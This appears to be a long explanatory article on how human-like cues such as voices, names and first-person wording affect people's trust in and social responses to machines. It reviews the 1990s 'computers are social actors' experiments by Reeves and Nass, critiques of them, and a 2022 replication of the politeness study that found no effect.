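# Human-like voices and responses in machines: when they help users and when they mislead them

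## Human-like cues, social responses and misplaced trust

Many of the machines that people talk to have names and voices, and their replies may contain apologies, jokes or the word "I". Since the 1990s, researchers in psychology and computing have studied how these human-like cues change what users feel, believe and do.

Suppose someone who takes the painkiller Tylenol asks a smart speaker whether it is safe to add Topamax, a prescription drug. A warm voice replies, "Here's what I found," and reads out an answer. The warmth and the "I" don't indicate whether the answer is right. They may make the speaker more pleasant to use, but they may also make the person less likely to call a pharmacist.

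In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) tested how a voice and the word "I" affected the way 1,485 adults in the United States judged a system. Each participant clicked to send 20 ready-written questions, on subjects from cooking to medication, and got scripted answers. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a computer-generated female voice read them aloud. The answers opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". The voice raised ratings of how human-like the system was by about half a point at most, on a scale that went up to 25, and made identical answers seem slightly more accurate. Using "I" instead of "the system" made no difference to the human-likeness ratings. Participants were rating answers to somebody else's questions in a survey,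 and did not have to act on them, for example by taking a medicine.

### Kinds of cue

A human-like cue is a feature of a device that resembles a human one. It helps to sort cues into three groups:

- Identity cues give the device a persona, through a name, a face or a gender.
- Verbal cues lie in the wording: "I", small talk, expressions of sympathy.
- Non-verbal cues accompany the words. A voice is one, and so are pauses and a delay before the reply. In a text chat, emoticons and the dots that suggest typing do similar work.

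The sorting follows *Texting with Humanlike Conversational Agents* (Seeger, Pfeiffer and Heinzl, 2021), with one change. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) summarises that scheme as counting a chatbot's references to itself as identity cues. This section groups "I" with the wording instead, because a designer can remove it without changing the name or face.

The effect of one human-like cue can depend on which others accompany it. In an online experiment, Seeger and colleagues found that non-verbal cues made a chatbot seem less human on their own, but more human when combined with verbal or identity cues. An experimenter who changes the name, picture and style all at once therefore cannot tell which of them caused the effect. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by comparing eight chatbots, one for each combination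 of a human or machine-like picture, a human name or "bot#156", and a chatty or procedural style.

Some cues are probably stronger than others. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, count a human-sounding voice as a primary cue, along with a face, eye gaze, gestures and a human or animal shape. They hold that any one of these is enough to make people respond socially. They rank wording lower because its effect varies with the words used. For example, a water bottle labelled "drink me" may get more of a reaction than one labelled "drink it". Synthetic (computer-generated) speech is a primary cue if it sounds human, but ranks lower if it sounds like a machine. Cohn and colleagues found that the voice had a small effect on human-likeness and "I" had none. This fits the ranking, but they tested only one pair of phrases, which is weak evidence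 about wording in general.

### Believing and responding

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. It is an inference made by the user, as distinct from the human-like cues built into a device. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that research on robots often conflates the two, and they point out that either can occur without the other. People may not anthropomorphize a robot with carefully made human features, yet a user may see a personality in a plain computer that has none. In their example of a robot that backs away from an approaching person, one observer decides that the robot is frightened and another that it is politely giving way, which shows how much the interpretation depends on the observer.

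The kind of cue also affects which qualities people attribute to a machine. Phillips and de Visser cite earlier work in which facial features led people to credit robots with feelings and a sense of right and wrong, while arms and legs had more effect on what people thought the robot could physically do. On this evidence, a designer might give a hospital robot arms but no face.

A social response means behaving towards a machine by the rules used with people, whether or not one believes the machine is like a person. Someone who thanks the smart speaker for its answer about Topamax need not think that it will appreciate the thanks. One explanation is mindlessness, which means applying a familiar social rule automatically, without checking whether it fits. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass made the broadest claim of this sort, the media equation, which holds that people respond to media as they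 do to real people and places. The research programme "computers are social actors" (CASA) tests whether particular rules of human interaction carry over to computers.

A questionnaire about whether a system is like a person can miss a social response entirely, because a user may sincerely answer no and still have softened a criticism of the machine. For the same reason, reminding users that they are talking to a machine may change little, since many of them already knew that.

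The standard account of when people anthropomorphise is *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), which traces the tendency to three sources.

One reason people see human qualities in things is that they know more about being human than about being anything else. That knowledge comes readily to mind when they meet something unfamiliar, especially if it has a human feature. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article on Epley's research, gives eyes and a voice as examples of features that can trigger this.

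Another motive is the wish to understand and predict a device's behavior. When a gadget behaves erratically, people want an explanation, and an easy one is that it has intentions. Phillips and de Visser list technical malfunctions and unfamiliar devices among the situations that strengthen this motive.

The wish for company can also lead people to see human qualities in things that aren't human. In a study that Phillips and de Visser cite, people who felt more cut off from others described pets as more thoughtful, considerate and sympathetic than less isolated people did. Phillips and de Visser also report that reminding people of their existing social ties can weaken this tendency.

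If this is right, a designer who adds a voice mainly affects the first source. The other two depend on the user and the situation, so the same speaker may seem like a tool to one member of a household and like company to another. The experiment by Seeger and colleagues is consistent with this: people's general readiness to anthropomorphise and the kind of task the chatbot was doing both greatly affected how human it seemed to them.

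### From cue to outcome

The worry about the kitchen speaker, and the hope for it, both rest on a chain of steps:

cue → anthropomorphism or social response → trust → reliance → benefit or harm

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a device. Researchers measure it with questionnaires or infer it from behaviour. Reliance is acting on what the device says or does. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on pilots, plant operators and other users of automatic systems, Lee and See stress the difference between the two. They describe trust as an attitude that guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not switch it on, because there is no time or setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

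Calibration is the match between how much a user relies on a device and how reliable it is. Lee and See apply the term to trust, calling it overtrust when it exceeds what the system can do and distrust when it falls short. In one case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after its automatic navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust led some paper mill operators to reject automatic controllers, and they lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

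People can misjudge machines that have no human-like cues, such as a ship's navigation system or a mill controller, so misplaced reliance on a talking device does not by itself show that the talking caused it. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that trust in chatbots is often higher, quicker to form and less well calibrated than trust in industrial automation, because chatbots work in areas where people are used to human advice. This is plausible, but to establish it, researchers would need to compare trust in both kinds of machine with known error rates for each.

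Each step in the chain from human-like cues to reliance needs its own evidence. Cohn and colleagues tested the step from cue to anthropomorphism and asked separately about accuracy, trustworthiness and whether participants would check an answer elsewhere. People who say they would check may not do so. Many studies also measure social presence, the sense of being with someone, which belongs near the start of the chain and does not measure reliance. A clear voice may also lead people to act on advice simply because they understood it, without thinking of the device as a person.

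Experimenters use random assignment to find out whether a cue caused a difference. Chance decides which participants hear the warm voice and which hear the plain one, so age, loneliness and other characteristics should be spread about evenly between the groups. Experimenters often report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If trust averages 5.0 with one voice and 4.6 with the other, and the standard deviation is 0.8, then d = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Researchers can be more confident in a result if a direct replication, which repeats the study with the same procedure, gives a similar one.

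### Help, and four ways to mislead

Human-like cues help when they make a device easier to use or its output easier to understand, give comfort, or improve learning. They should make devices easier to use because, according to Lombard and Xu, people spend less mental effort when an exchange with a machine resembles ordinary human communication. Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) think research has dwelt too much on the risks. In *Humanizing Machines*, they point to uses in teaching, online medical consultations and legal tools for people without legal training. Participants in the *From Fixed to Flexible* study (2026) generally spoke well of highly human-like agents and reported a sense of collaboration, including many who regarded the agent mainly as a tool.

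A human-like cue misleads users when it causes them to believe something false or to rely on the device more than they should.

People may trust a machine to be more reliable than it is, because a fluent, confident answer sounds as if it comes from someone who knows. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* connects this with the halo effect, in which one good quality, such as fluency, makes people assume others. Someone asking a kitchen speaker about the drug Topamax may know that it is a machine and still take its confident manner as evidence that its answer is correct.

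Misplaced trust may concern whether the device understands or feels. Monti et al. (2026) raise this question about Replika, a companion chatbot, and worry about users expecting care from something that cannot care. Borges and Gill describe Liv, an AI agent that Borges built and added to his friends' group chats. One friend posted a photograph of her baby and was hurt when Liv did not react. This is a single anecdote from the person who made the agent, but it shows that the harm can be unexpected, since the friend felt snubbed by a program's silence.

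Misplaced trust may concern whether the user is dealing with a human. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) describes a customer who takes a complaint to a train company and reaches a chatbot. The company does not always reveal that it is a chatbot, and stock phrases such as "I am sorry to hear that you are unhappy with our service" obscure the fact further. Disclosure, which means telling users that they are dealing with a machine, is aimed at this error but does nothing directly about the other three errors.

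Finally, the belief may be about whose interests the device serves. Xiao and colleagues distinguish the purposes of designers, such as winning trust and encouraging participation, from those of users, who may want sympathy or just a quick answer. These purposes can differ without the user noticing. When a customer wants a human, the train company's chatbot may politely ask them to try the chatbot first, which also keeps them away from the staff. In the group chat, the baby's photograph went into a memory store that belonged to one member, and nobody had explained this to the mother.

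The same human-like cue can both help and mislead a user. A sympathetic sentence may comfort someone and also lead them to conclude that the machine is concerned. Responding socially to a machine is not in itself an error, since a person can say "thank you" to a smart speaker without believing anything false about it.

### The price of checking less

How much harm a cue does through misplaced reliance depends heavily on how often the device is wrong. The numbers that follow are invented.

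Suppose a device gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong. Users check 40% of the answers when the voice is plain and 10% when it is warm. They choose which answers to check at random, and checking catches every error. On average, users catch 12 errors and miss 18 with the plain voice, and catch 3 and miss 27 with the warm voice. If a better device gave only 2 wrong answers in 100 and users checked at the same rates, they would miss an average of 1.2 errors with the plain voice and 1.8 with the warm voice.

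| Wrong answers per 100 | Errors that get through, plain voice | Errors that get through, warm voice | Extra errors with the warm voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 27 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

If a share e of n answers is wrong and users check a share c of the answers, n × e × (1 − c) errors get through. The warm voice multiplies that number by one and a half in both rows, which adds 9 errors with the poor device and fewer than one with the good device.

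With either device, the warm voice also leads users to make 30 fewer checks, which saves them time. If each check takes a minute, random checking finds an average of one error every 3 minutes 20 seconds with the poor device and one every 50 minutes with the good one. Fifty minutes is too long to spend finding an error in a pancake recipe, but it may be worth spending to catch a dangerous combination of drugs. Xiao and colleagues recommend that designers match the strength of human-like cues to the system's competence. This arithmetic gives their recommendation some support, but it implies that designers should also match the cues to the stakes of a mistake.

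Two of the example's assumptions are doubtful. First, it leaves out users who reject correct answers, as the mill operators in effect did. If a friendlier voice persuades such users to act on a device that is right 98 times in 100, the extra reliance is a gain. Second, it assumes that users check answers at random, which real users do not. If users of the poor device with the warm voice make only 10 checks, but choose the answers that look most doubtful and all 10 turn out to be wrong, 20 errors get through. That is almost as few as the 18 that remain after 40 random checks with the plain voice. A cue that makes every answer sound equally sure would remove that advantage, even if people checked just as often.

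## The early laboratory experiments and their authors' explanation

The idea that people treat machines socially without meaning to comes largely from experiments that Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and their colleagues ran at Stanford University in the 1990s. Most of their computers displayed plain text or played speech, and none could hold a real conversation. Reeves and Nass set out the claim known as the media equation in their 1996 book, *The Media Equation*, which drew on 35 studies of computers, television and film.

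### Replacing a person with a computer

The researcher starts with a published finding about how people treat one another, such as that people like those who flatter them, and replaces one of the people with a computer. This gives the prediction that people will like computers that flatter them. The researcher then repeats the original experiment with the same substitution. If a human tutor praised students in the original, a computer tutor praises them in the new version. A matching result supports the media equation. The experiments on computers make up the CASA programme.

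This gave Reeves and Nass ready-made procedures and measures. It also meant they did not have to ask people directly whether they treat computers as people.

Most CASA experiments compared one computer with another, then compared the result with an older finding about how people treat each other. This design can show that a social rule affects behavior in the same direction in both cases, but not that the effect is equally strong, because no participant deals with a human under the same conditions. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz later challenged the view that people behave the same way with computers as they do with people.

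Paul Dourish, then at Apple's research laboratories, also objected to the social rules used as starting material. In a review with the same title as the book, *The Media Equation*, he complained that the rules were very broad and ignored the situations in which people follow them. The complaint is fair for a rule like "people like those who flatter them", since flattery from a salesperson often has the opposite effect.

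### The politeness experiment

In the best-known CASA experiment, Reeves and Nass tested whether people would be as considerate towards a computer as they are towards another person. Voters, for example, tend to answer more kindly when a mayor asks "How am I doing?" than when a pollster asks them about the mayor.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the procedure in detail, working from the original scripts. It had four stages:

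1. Tutoring. The computer displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on a first date. After each fact, participants marked how much they already knew about it. The experimenters told them that their answers would affect which facts they saw, but everyone got the same 20 in the same order.
2. Testing. Participants took a 12-question multiple-choice test. They believed that every question had a correct answer, which was untrue.
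3. Scoring. The computer went through the test and told every participant that the same 8 answers were right. It also displayed praise for its own teaching, for example "this computer performed extremely well."
4. Evaluation. Participants rated the sessions on 21 items, using adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "fair". One group did this on the computer that had taught them, another on an identical computer in the next room, and a third on paper.

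The self-praise made the polite answer obvious. Everyone had been through the same session, so its quality could not explain a difference between the groups.

The experimenters also removed most human-like cues. The computer had no voice or face, never used the word "I", and addressed participants as "you" rather than by name. It still used language, took turns and did a tutor's job, and Reeves and Nass thought this was enough to make people respond to it socially.

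There were 10 Stanford undergraduates in each group. Heyselaar gives these results for the two groups that used a computer for the evaluation:

| | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, on a 10-point index | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Average spread of answers to each item | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Reeves and Nass had predicted both differences. People who tell white lies say much the same thing, while honest answers vary, so politeness should make ratings both higher and more alike.

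Published descriptions of the experiment vary. The book describes 22 participants in two groups, with the second computer on the other side of the room, and treats the paper questionnaire as a separate study. In the journal version, Nass, Moon and Carney report 30 people in three groups. In both versions, people who answered on paper were less positive than those who answered on the computer that had taught them. This helps rule out the second computer's position as the explanation for the difference, although filling in a form by hand differs from typing in other ways.

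The size of the difference is much less certain than its direction. Heyselaar reports a t value of 3.5, which is the gap between the groups divided by its standard error. The standard error measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one sample of students to another. The observed gap was 1.1 points, so the standard error is 1.1 / 3.5, or about 0.31 points, and the true gap could plausibly be anything from 0.4 to 1.8 points.

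With 10 people in each group, that t value corresponds to an effect size (d) of about 1.6, twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. But in a study this small, d has to reach about 0.9 for the difference to pass the usual significance test. A real but moderate effect would usually fail that test, and if it passed, it would look bigger than it was. The figure of 1.6 may well be an overestimate, and Heyselaar's repetition with 132 people found no gap.

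Even if the result is correct, it shows only what participants said. Those who rated the computer more kindly did not necessarily think it had taught well, and the experiment did not measure whether they relied on it more. If the ratings misled anyone, they misled the people who read them later. Reeves and Nass made this point when they advised companies not to let the computer that demonstrates a product also ask for opinions of it.

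### Voices as speakers

Nass, Moon and Carney repeated the experiment with another 30 people, using voices instead of text. One group heard the tutor's voice ask for the ratings, another heard a different voice on a different computer, and a third answered on paper. Participants again rated the tutor more positively when its own voice asked for the ratings, but they responded no more socially to voices than earlier participants had to text. Reeves and Nass concluded that it takes very little to make people respond socially. They may be right, but groups of 10 are too small to rule out a moderate difference between voice and text.

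In that experiment a new voice always came with a new computer. To separate the two, Nass and his colleague Steuer had participants take a spoken tutoring session and then hear a spoken evaluation of the tutor. The evaluation came from the same computer or a different one, and in the same voice or a different one. Lombard and Xu report that changing the voice affected how accurate and fair the evaluation seemed more than changing the computer did. Participants also thought the tutor had done better when a different voice praised it, even if both voices came from the same computer, so they apparently took the second voice to be a different speaker.

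According to an early press release from the Stanford University News Service, participants disliked and distrusted a computer that praised itself in its own voice. They thought a second voice that criticised the tutor was smarter but less friendly than one that gave praise.

Nass and his colleagues used this finding to advise designers that a narrator's voice can credibly praise other parts of a website. But if one company wrote the words for both voices, the praise is no more independent than self-praise, and the change of voice hides that. A human-like cue could then mislead users about whose interests a device serves, even if they know it is a machine.

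### Male and female voices

Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested with forty people whether a voice alone would bring out gender stereotypes. A computer with a recorded male or female voice taught them about computers and technology (a stereotypically male subject) and love and relationships (a stereotypically female one). A second computer, also with a male or female voice, then praised the tutor.

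Participants rated the female-voiced tutor as more informative about love and relationships and less informative about technology. They also found praise from a male voice more convincing. Afterwards, all of them said that male-voiced and female-voiced computers were no different and that applying gender stereotypes to a computer would be ludicrous.

The experimenters did not deceive anyone about where the voices came from. However, a recorded voice belongs to an actual man or woman, so participants may have been stereotyping the person who made the recording. A later experiment reduced this problem by using synthetic speech that nobody could mistake for a person's. The "male" voice had a fundamental frequency (heard as pitch) of 115 hertz, and the "female" voice had one of 220 hertz. The computer described a series of dilemmas, each with two options, and argued for one of them. Participants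 accepted the "male" voice's suggestions more often. They rated the voice that matched their own gender as more trustworthy and attractive.

This experiment comes closer than the politeness experiment to showing that a human-like cue affects reliance, because participants accepted or rejected advice. The pitch of a synthetic voice has no bearing on whether an argument is sound, so if it changes which arguments people accept, it has misled some of them. However, the dilemmas were laboratory exercises, and their outcomes did not affect participants. The earlier finding with recorded voices also looks less secure now, because Jones and Zellou, in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, tested the same idea with modern synthetic voices and found no effect of gender.

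### Speaking to the computer

Other experiments varied how people answered the machine. In 1997 Nass and Gorin had participants respond to statements such as "I never lie", where the honest answer differs from the respectable one. People who answered by voice gave more respectable answers than those who used a mouse, a keyboard or handwriting. Computers that accepted handwriting were also new at the time, so novelty alone does not explain the result.

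Nass argued that people normally speak only to someone nearby, so talking to a computer makes them feel that somebody is there, and they become more careful. A simpler possibility is that people speaking aloud in a laboratory worry that an actual person will overhear them. Either way, the finding matters for uses such as medical questionnaires, where a guarded answer about drinking or drugs could do harm.

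Sharon Oviatt and her colleagues at the Oregon Graduate Institute studied what people do when a computer fails to recognise their speech. Their participants repeated themselves until the system understood. When errors were frequent, they pronounced words more precisely and said "um" and "uh" less, much as people do with a listener who is hard of hearing. Nass counted this as a social response, but it is weak evidence for one, because someone who thought of the computer purely as equipment might also speak more clearly, as they might into a poor microphone.

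### Voices with a personality

The last of the early voice studies tested whether people prefer a voice with a personality like their own. Nass and Lee set up a bookselling website on which a synthetic voice read book descriptions. They made the voice sound extroverted or introverted by changing its speed, volume, pitch and pitch range. Some listeners were extroverts and others were introverts.

When the voice matched the listener's personality, people liked it more, trusted the descriptions and the reviewer more, and were more likely to buy the book. It made no difference whether the listener's own way of speaking resembled the synthetic voice.

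Listeners who enjoyed the website more benefited from the matching voice. But a matching voice does not make a book description more accurate, so a shop that matched its voice to each customer could raise trust without giving better information. Nass and his colleagues concluded that choosing a synthetic voice is like casting an actor. They left open whether users should choose the voice themselves. They also left open whether a synthetic voice should say "I" and how a voice should match a face, and later experiments studied these two questions.

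### Teammates and bossy computers

Two experiments with text show that the programme studied more than manners and stereotypes, and that its results did not all support the same conclusion.

In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) asked 56 undergraduates to imagine being stranded in a desert and to rank 12 items, including a flashlight, a mirror and two quarts of vodka, by importance for survival. Each student then exchanged views with a computer and made a final ranking. The computer's ranking always differed from the student's initial ranking to the same degree. If a student put an item second, for example, the computer put it fifth.

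The experimenters told half of the students that they and the computer belonged to the "blue team", and told the others that they were working as individuals. They also told half of each group that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only their own work counted.

Students who shared an evaluation with the computer felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The results for the rankings imply an effect size of about 0.9. The team name had no effect on any of these measures.

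Nass and colleagues presented this as evidence that people can treat computers as teammates. But people who share a mark with a partner have a practical reason to take the partner's views seriously, whether the partner is a person or a program. The team name was a better test of a purely social response, and it did not produce one. In one of the human studies that Nass and colleagues cite, badges and a sign on the door were enough to make participants more open to messages from their own team. The experiment with computers did not reproduce that result. Nass and colleagues suggested that a team name might also have no effect between people who know that they don't depend on each other, but they had no human group with which to check this.

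The other experiment, reported in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995), gave computers a personality through wording. The 48 participants, whom a personality test had classed as dominant or submissive, worked on the same desert problem with a computer. The dominant computer used assertions and commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The submissive one put the same information as questions and suggestions, expressed low confidence and went second.

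Participants recognised the difference between the two computers. Those who got a computer like themselves rated it as more competent, enjoyed the session more and were more satisfied with their own performance. The higher competence ratings are worrying because both computers offered the same information.

This experiment changed the wording, the stated confidence and the order of turns together, so it does not show which of them mattered. Unlike a friendly tone, expressed confidence normally helps a listener judge how far to rely on what someone says. Participants could not use it that way here, because the confidence level came with the assigned personality and was unrelated to the quality of the advice.

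### Mindlessness and old brains

The participants in these experiments were used to computers and said they would never be polite to one. Why, then, did they behave as though a computer had feelings?

In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) attributed people's social responses to computers to mindlessness, a concept they took from the psychologist Ellen Langer. On this account, when a computer asks "How did this computer do?", participants follow the social rule for answering someone who asks about themselves. They know that the machine has no feelings to hurt, but do not stop to apply that knowledge.

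Nass and Moon reviewed several kinds of evidence for this. People overuse social categories, as they did with male and female voices. They also carry over to computers well-practised habits that need no thought, such as politeness and returning favours. In an American experiment, people gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different one. In Japan, people also returned the favour to a second computer if it was the same brand as the first. People learn this habit from their culture, even if it is automatic.

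The third kind of evidence was what Nass and Moon called premature cognitive commitment, which means accepting a label and never reconsidering it. Participants watched the same news and entertainment clips either on one television labelled for both or on two televisions, each labelled for one kind of programme. Those who watched on two televisions rated the news as more informative and the entertainment as more enjoyable than those who watched on one. Dourish thought this revealed more about American broadcasting than about how people treat technology. Viewers who know that specialist channels exist may reasonably expect more from them, and Reeves and Nass found in a further experiment that participants had probably been thinking of networks.

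Reeves and Nass added an evolutionary explanation, writing that modern media "engage old brains". They argued that for nearly all of human history, only people behaved socially, so the brain did not need to tell real social behaviour from an imitation. When in doubt, it was safer to treat something as human.

Nass later developed this argument for speech in particular, with his colleague Gong. It runs roughly as follows:

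- Only humans can produce speech, and they are unusually well equipped to recognise it. Even day-old babies show more activity in the left half of the brain for speech than for other sounds.
- Throughout evolution, then, hearing speech meant that a person was nearby. Those who wondered whether it really was a person would have lost time that they needed for deciding how to respond.
- The brain's test for speech is also a loose one. The right ear, which feeds the left half of the brain, has an advantage for nonsense syllables, for foreign languages and even for speech played backwards.
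- Synthetic speech therefore passes the test, and people apply to it what they know about human voices, including gender and personality.

The facts about hearing make it plausible that a synthetic voice gets special attention, but they do not show that the brain treats its source as a person, which the argument depends on. The politeness experiments also fit the account poorly. If speech is the decisive sign of a human being, a talking computer ought to get a stronger response than a silent one, but Reeves and Nass found no difference. Writing is also far too recent for people to have evolved a response to text on a screen. The authors dealt with this by allowing many triggers. Lombard and Xu cite a list by Nass that includes language, voice, a face, displays of emotion, interactivity and filling a human role. The list accounts for the results, but it makes speech one trigger among several.

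Mindlessness and old brains are different explanations, although their authors used them side by side. If people respond socially to machines out of habit, someone who grows up with talking machines may learn other habits, whereas a response that evolved should not change in a few decades, as Heyselaar points out. The early experiments could not separate the two explanations, because every participant had grown up when hardly anything except a person answered back.

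### The claim about everyone

Reeves and Nass wrote that "*All* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media". They said this held for every group they had tested, including children, business people and technology experts.

Reeves and Nass accepted that people can overcome a social response by thinking, as someone at a frightening film can keep repeating that it is only a film. But they thought that this took effort, was hard to keep up and rarely happened when people were tired or busy.

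This exception makes the claim difficult to test, because politeness to a computer can be explained as an automatic response and a lack of politeness as the result of thinking hard. To test the claim, a researcher would have to specify in advance how much thought is enough to stop the response, and then vary the amount of thought, for example by giving some participants a second task to do at the same time. Lombard and Xu make the related criticism that CASA lacked explicit propositions for researchers to test and refine.

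### Did participants believe in the machine, or think of its programmer?

The authors considered two other explanations in detail. The first was that participants really believed the computer was like a person. To guard against this, Reeves and Nass chose people with long experience of computers. All used one daily, and many wrote programs. When the experimenters explained the politeness prediction afterwards, every participant denied having changed an answer to be polite.

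That is good evidence against a conscious belief that the computer had feelings, but it doesn't rule out every meaning of "anthropomorphism". Reeves and Nass defined the word as the mistaken belief that an inanimate object is human, which hardly anyone holds. A broader definition includes attributing feelings to a machine. A participant could have had a vague sense that the computer was pleased with itself without believing that it was a person. Nass's own use of the word changed. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, a seminar announcement, Nass (1992) described the early results as showing that experienced computer users "exhibit anthropomorphism".

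The other explanation is that people were being polite to the programmer. This would make their behaviour reasonable, since the programmer is a person and might read the ratings. Reeves and Nass replied that nobody said they had thought about the programmer, even when asked directly. They also noted that participants who used two computers assumed the same person had programmed both. If participants had been sparing that person's feelings, they should have been just as kind on the second machine.

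The second reply is better, because the first relies on participants' reports of their own thoughts, and Reeves and Nass say elsewhere in the book that such reports are untrustworthy. They reject participants' denials of being polite, so they can't put much weight on the same people's denials of thinking about a programmer.

Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, directly tested whether people have the programmer in mind when they respond to a computer. All participants had the same exchange with a computer, but the experimenters told some that they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with the programmers. If people always have the programmer in mind, the two groups should have responded alike, but they responded differently. A second study, which replaced the programmer with an imagined person in another room, also found differences.

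These results are evidence against the idea that people ordinarily respond to a computer exactly as they would if they had its programmer in mind. But being told that they are dealing with a programmer may make people think about programmers far more than they normally would, so a fainter awareness of the people behind a machine could still affect an ordinary session.

Dourish also objected to the authors' treatment of the programmer. He wrote that if he throws away a newspaper because an article has annoyed him, he is not reacting to the newspaper as a social actor. Similarly, a visitor can learn something about the person inside an office from its open door without responding socially to the door. An object can carry social meaning without anyone treating it as a person. This objection may be stronger for today's assistants than it was in 1996, because people now know that a company trains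 and adjusts the system they are talking to.

### From the laboratory to products

The early studies were small (20 to 56 participants where a number is reported), and Dourish believed most of the participants were Stanford students. Random assignment doesn't make a sample of students representative of people who are older, less educated or less at ease with computers, so it gives little support to a claim about all people.

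Reeves and Nass also wanted to influence design. Reeves (1997) describes a tutorial in which he and Nass took designers through 24 ideas from social science and applied them to interfaces. According to Dourish, the two and their students had worked with Microsoft, and the book's preface mentions their pleasure at seeing some of the work in its products. The people judging whether social rules apply to computers were therefore also advising a company on how to use those rules, though this does not discredit the experiments.

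Some of Reeves and Nass's advice would help users whether or not they treat a computer as a person. They recommended that software use full sentences instead of messages like "Abort, Retry, Fail?" and stop offering options that are unavailable. They presented these as rules of polite conversation, but following them also makes software easier to understand.

Other advice from Reeves and Nass depends on the program having a human-like character. In one project they describe, a bug made an on-screen character vanish, and users were upset because they thought it had left in anger. Reeves and Nass concluded that characters should say goodbye before they leave. For users who want to replace a character but feel rude about it, they suggested an invitation that begins "It's been really fun working with you". The line might well put people at ease, but it also implies that the program has been having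 fun, and it is needed only because the designers gave the program a character.

The main product that the preface mentions is Microsoft Bob, which used cartoon characters to guide people around a home computer. Dourish remarked that most people seemed to regard it as an insult to their intelligence. Bob could have failed for many reasons, so its unpopularity does not refute the media equation. But Microsoft could learn little from the experiments about how its customers would feel after a month of use. The teammate study, for example, took about 50 minutes, and participants did not have to work with the same computer again the next day.

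## Repetitions of the early experiments and the revised explanations

Heyselaar published the first direct replication of the politeness experiment in 2023, almost thirty years after the original report. Heyselaar thinks the theory itself discouraged earlier attempts. If social responses to computers come from brains that evolved long before computers, thirty years should make no difference, so researchers would see little point in checking.

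### The politeness experiment repeated

In 2022 Heyselaar used the original scripts with 132 people from the participant pool at Radboud University in the Netherlands. As before, a desktop computer taught and tested them and praised its own teaching. Then 74 of them used that computer to rate the sessions, and 58 used an identical one in the next room.

| | Original, same computer | Original, different computer | Replication, same computer | Replication, different computer |
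|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, on a 10-point index | 5.6 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Average spread of answers to each item | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Neither of the original differences appeared. The effect size for the ratings was d = −0.03, meaning that people who stayed at the same computer rated it very slightly less kindly, but a gap that small is indistinguishable from none.

How much this says about the original depends on what each experiment was able to detect. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment gives a significant result when an effect of a certain size is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of n people each, the smallest effect that an experiment can detect with 80% power is roughly

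d ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the number of standard errors a result needs to pass the usual test, and 0.84, the extra margin that lets 80% of results pass it. With 10 people per group, the formula gives 2.8 × 0.447, or 1.25. An exact calculation, which allows for the extra uncertainty in very small samples, gives about 1.3, a very large effect for social psychology. If the true effect had been a medium 0.5, an experiment of that size would have found it less than one time in five.

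Heyselaar planned to detect an effect of 0.5, which requires 64 people per group (2.8 × √(2/64) is about 0.5). Based on the group sizes, the true effect in 2022 plausibly lies between about −0.4 and 0.3. This rules out both a medium effect and anything like the original 1.6, at least for these participants and this computer. It doesn't rule out a small effect of 0.2, which would require about 390 people per group to detect reliably. But if ratings were as spread out as in the original, an effect of 0.2 would shift them by only about 0.14 points on the 10-point index, which few companies that collect customer ratings would notice.

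### Were people polite to both computers?

Heyselaar suggests that the theory could still be right. People now often assume that devices share data through the cloud, so participants may have been polite in both rooms because they thought the computer that taught them would see what they typed next door.

If so, both groups should resemble the polite group in the original, with high ratings that vary little. They do, since both averages are close to the original 5.6 and the spreads of 2.2 and 2.1 are nearer to 2.0 than to 2.5. This is weak evidence, though, because it compares Stanford undergraduates of the early 1990s with people in the Netherlands thirty years later. The later participants may have liked the session more, or found the facts about American teenagers more informative because they were about a foreign country.

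For the revised explanation to hold, participants must have believed that the computers shared data and also cared what the first computer would find out. Someone who expected the researcher to read the ratings might have been equally kind in both rooms without considering the computer's feelings.

The original experiment had a third group that could have helped here, the one that answered on paper. Heyselaar left it out because writing by hand differs from typing, so a difference between paper and computer would be hard to interpret. That objection is fair if the paper ratings had come out lower, since the cause could have been either politeness to the computers or the change to handwriting. But if the paper ratings had also averaged about 5.7, it would have been difficult to maintain that people were being polite on both computers, because a sheet of paper is not connected to anything.

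A future replication could get the same information without changing how people answer. The experimenter could visibly disconnect the second computer from the network, or ask participants at the end whether they thought the two machines were sharing data.

### Does the effect need new technology?

Heyselaar concludes that the social response is real but short-lived, and that people show it only towards emerging technology. The original participants used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing. A computer that commented on their work and its own was new to them. By 2022 such computers were no longer new. If this explanation is right, today's chatbots and robots will lose their social effect within a generation.

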